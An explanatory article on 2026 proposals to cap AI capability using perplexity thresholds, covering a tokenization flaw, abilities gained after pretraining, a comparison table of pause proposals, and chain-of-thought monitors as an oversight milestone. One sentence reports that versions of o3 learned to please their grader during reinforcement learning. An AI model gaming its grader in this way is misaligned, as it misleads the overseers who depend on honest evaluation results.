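OpenAI had suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to concentrate on safety. On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise those limits as safety techniques and people's abilities improve. Crossing a limit would require proof of sufficient safeguards. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it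 or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

The proposed measure is perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. It equals *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a model with a loss of 0.7 has a perplexity of about 2, meaning that on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki (2026) had suggested the measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. According to figures in Free Press Journal, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and striking abilities in mathematics and computer security appeared below 0.8.

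Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He wrote that he doesn't know what they will be and that "we may not be testing for them today". Hopfield said something very similar in 2024, but Pachocki is in charge of research at a company that builds these models.

In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out a technical flaw in the measure. Companies divide text into tokens differently, and Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 80. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens, its loss per token is 0.80. If the other uses 125 tokens, its loss per token is 0.64. A limit of 0.70 would stop only the second company. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, though companies would still have to agree on a test text.

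Perplexity also doesn't measure abilities that models gain after pretraining. Pachocki admits, in a passage quoted in Mint's *Explained*, that reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Kaplan raised much the same objection when he compared OpenAI's losses with capability scores. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which would be unfortunate because versions of o3 increasingly learned to please their grader during that stage.

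### Understanding or safeguards

The proposals differ in what would allow developers to continue:

| Proposal | What developers would hold back | What would let them continue |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months, and audited protocols that make systems safe |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and public support |
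| Anthropic's delay, 2026 | Pretraining its next model | Better security and alignment, as judged by Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed law, 2026 | Training or releasing models above set levels of capability | Matching improvements in safety, as judged by an agency |
| Altman and Brockman, 2026 | Going beyond agreed limits on capability | Proof of sufficient safeguards |
| Pachocki, 2026 | Going beyond limits based on perplexity and other measurements | A milestone in the ability to "understand and monitor" AI behaviour |

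Nearly all of these conditions concern safeguards. Understanding could help a developer meet them. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists interpretability among Amodei's four priorities for the extra time, along with alignment, testing and better operations. But a developer could satisfy his proposed law with good test results and strong security and still be unable to explain why its model behaves well.

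Only Pachocki explicitly includes understanding in the condition. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the programs that read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The successor might read the model's internal activity and explain what the model is doing, which would advance understanding. But it might instead just give better warnings, without anyone knowing why it works. Pachocki leaves the choice of milestone to an agreement that companies have not yet made.
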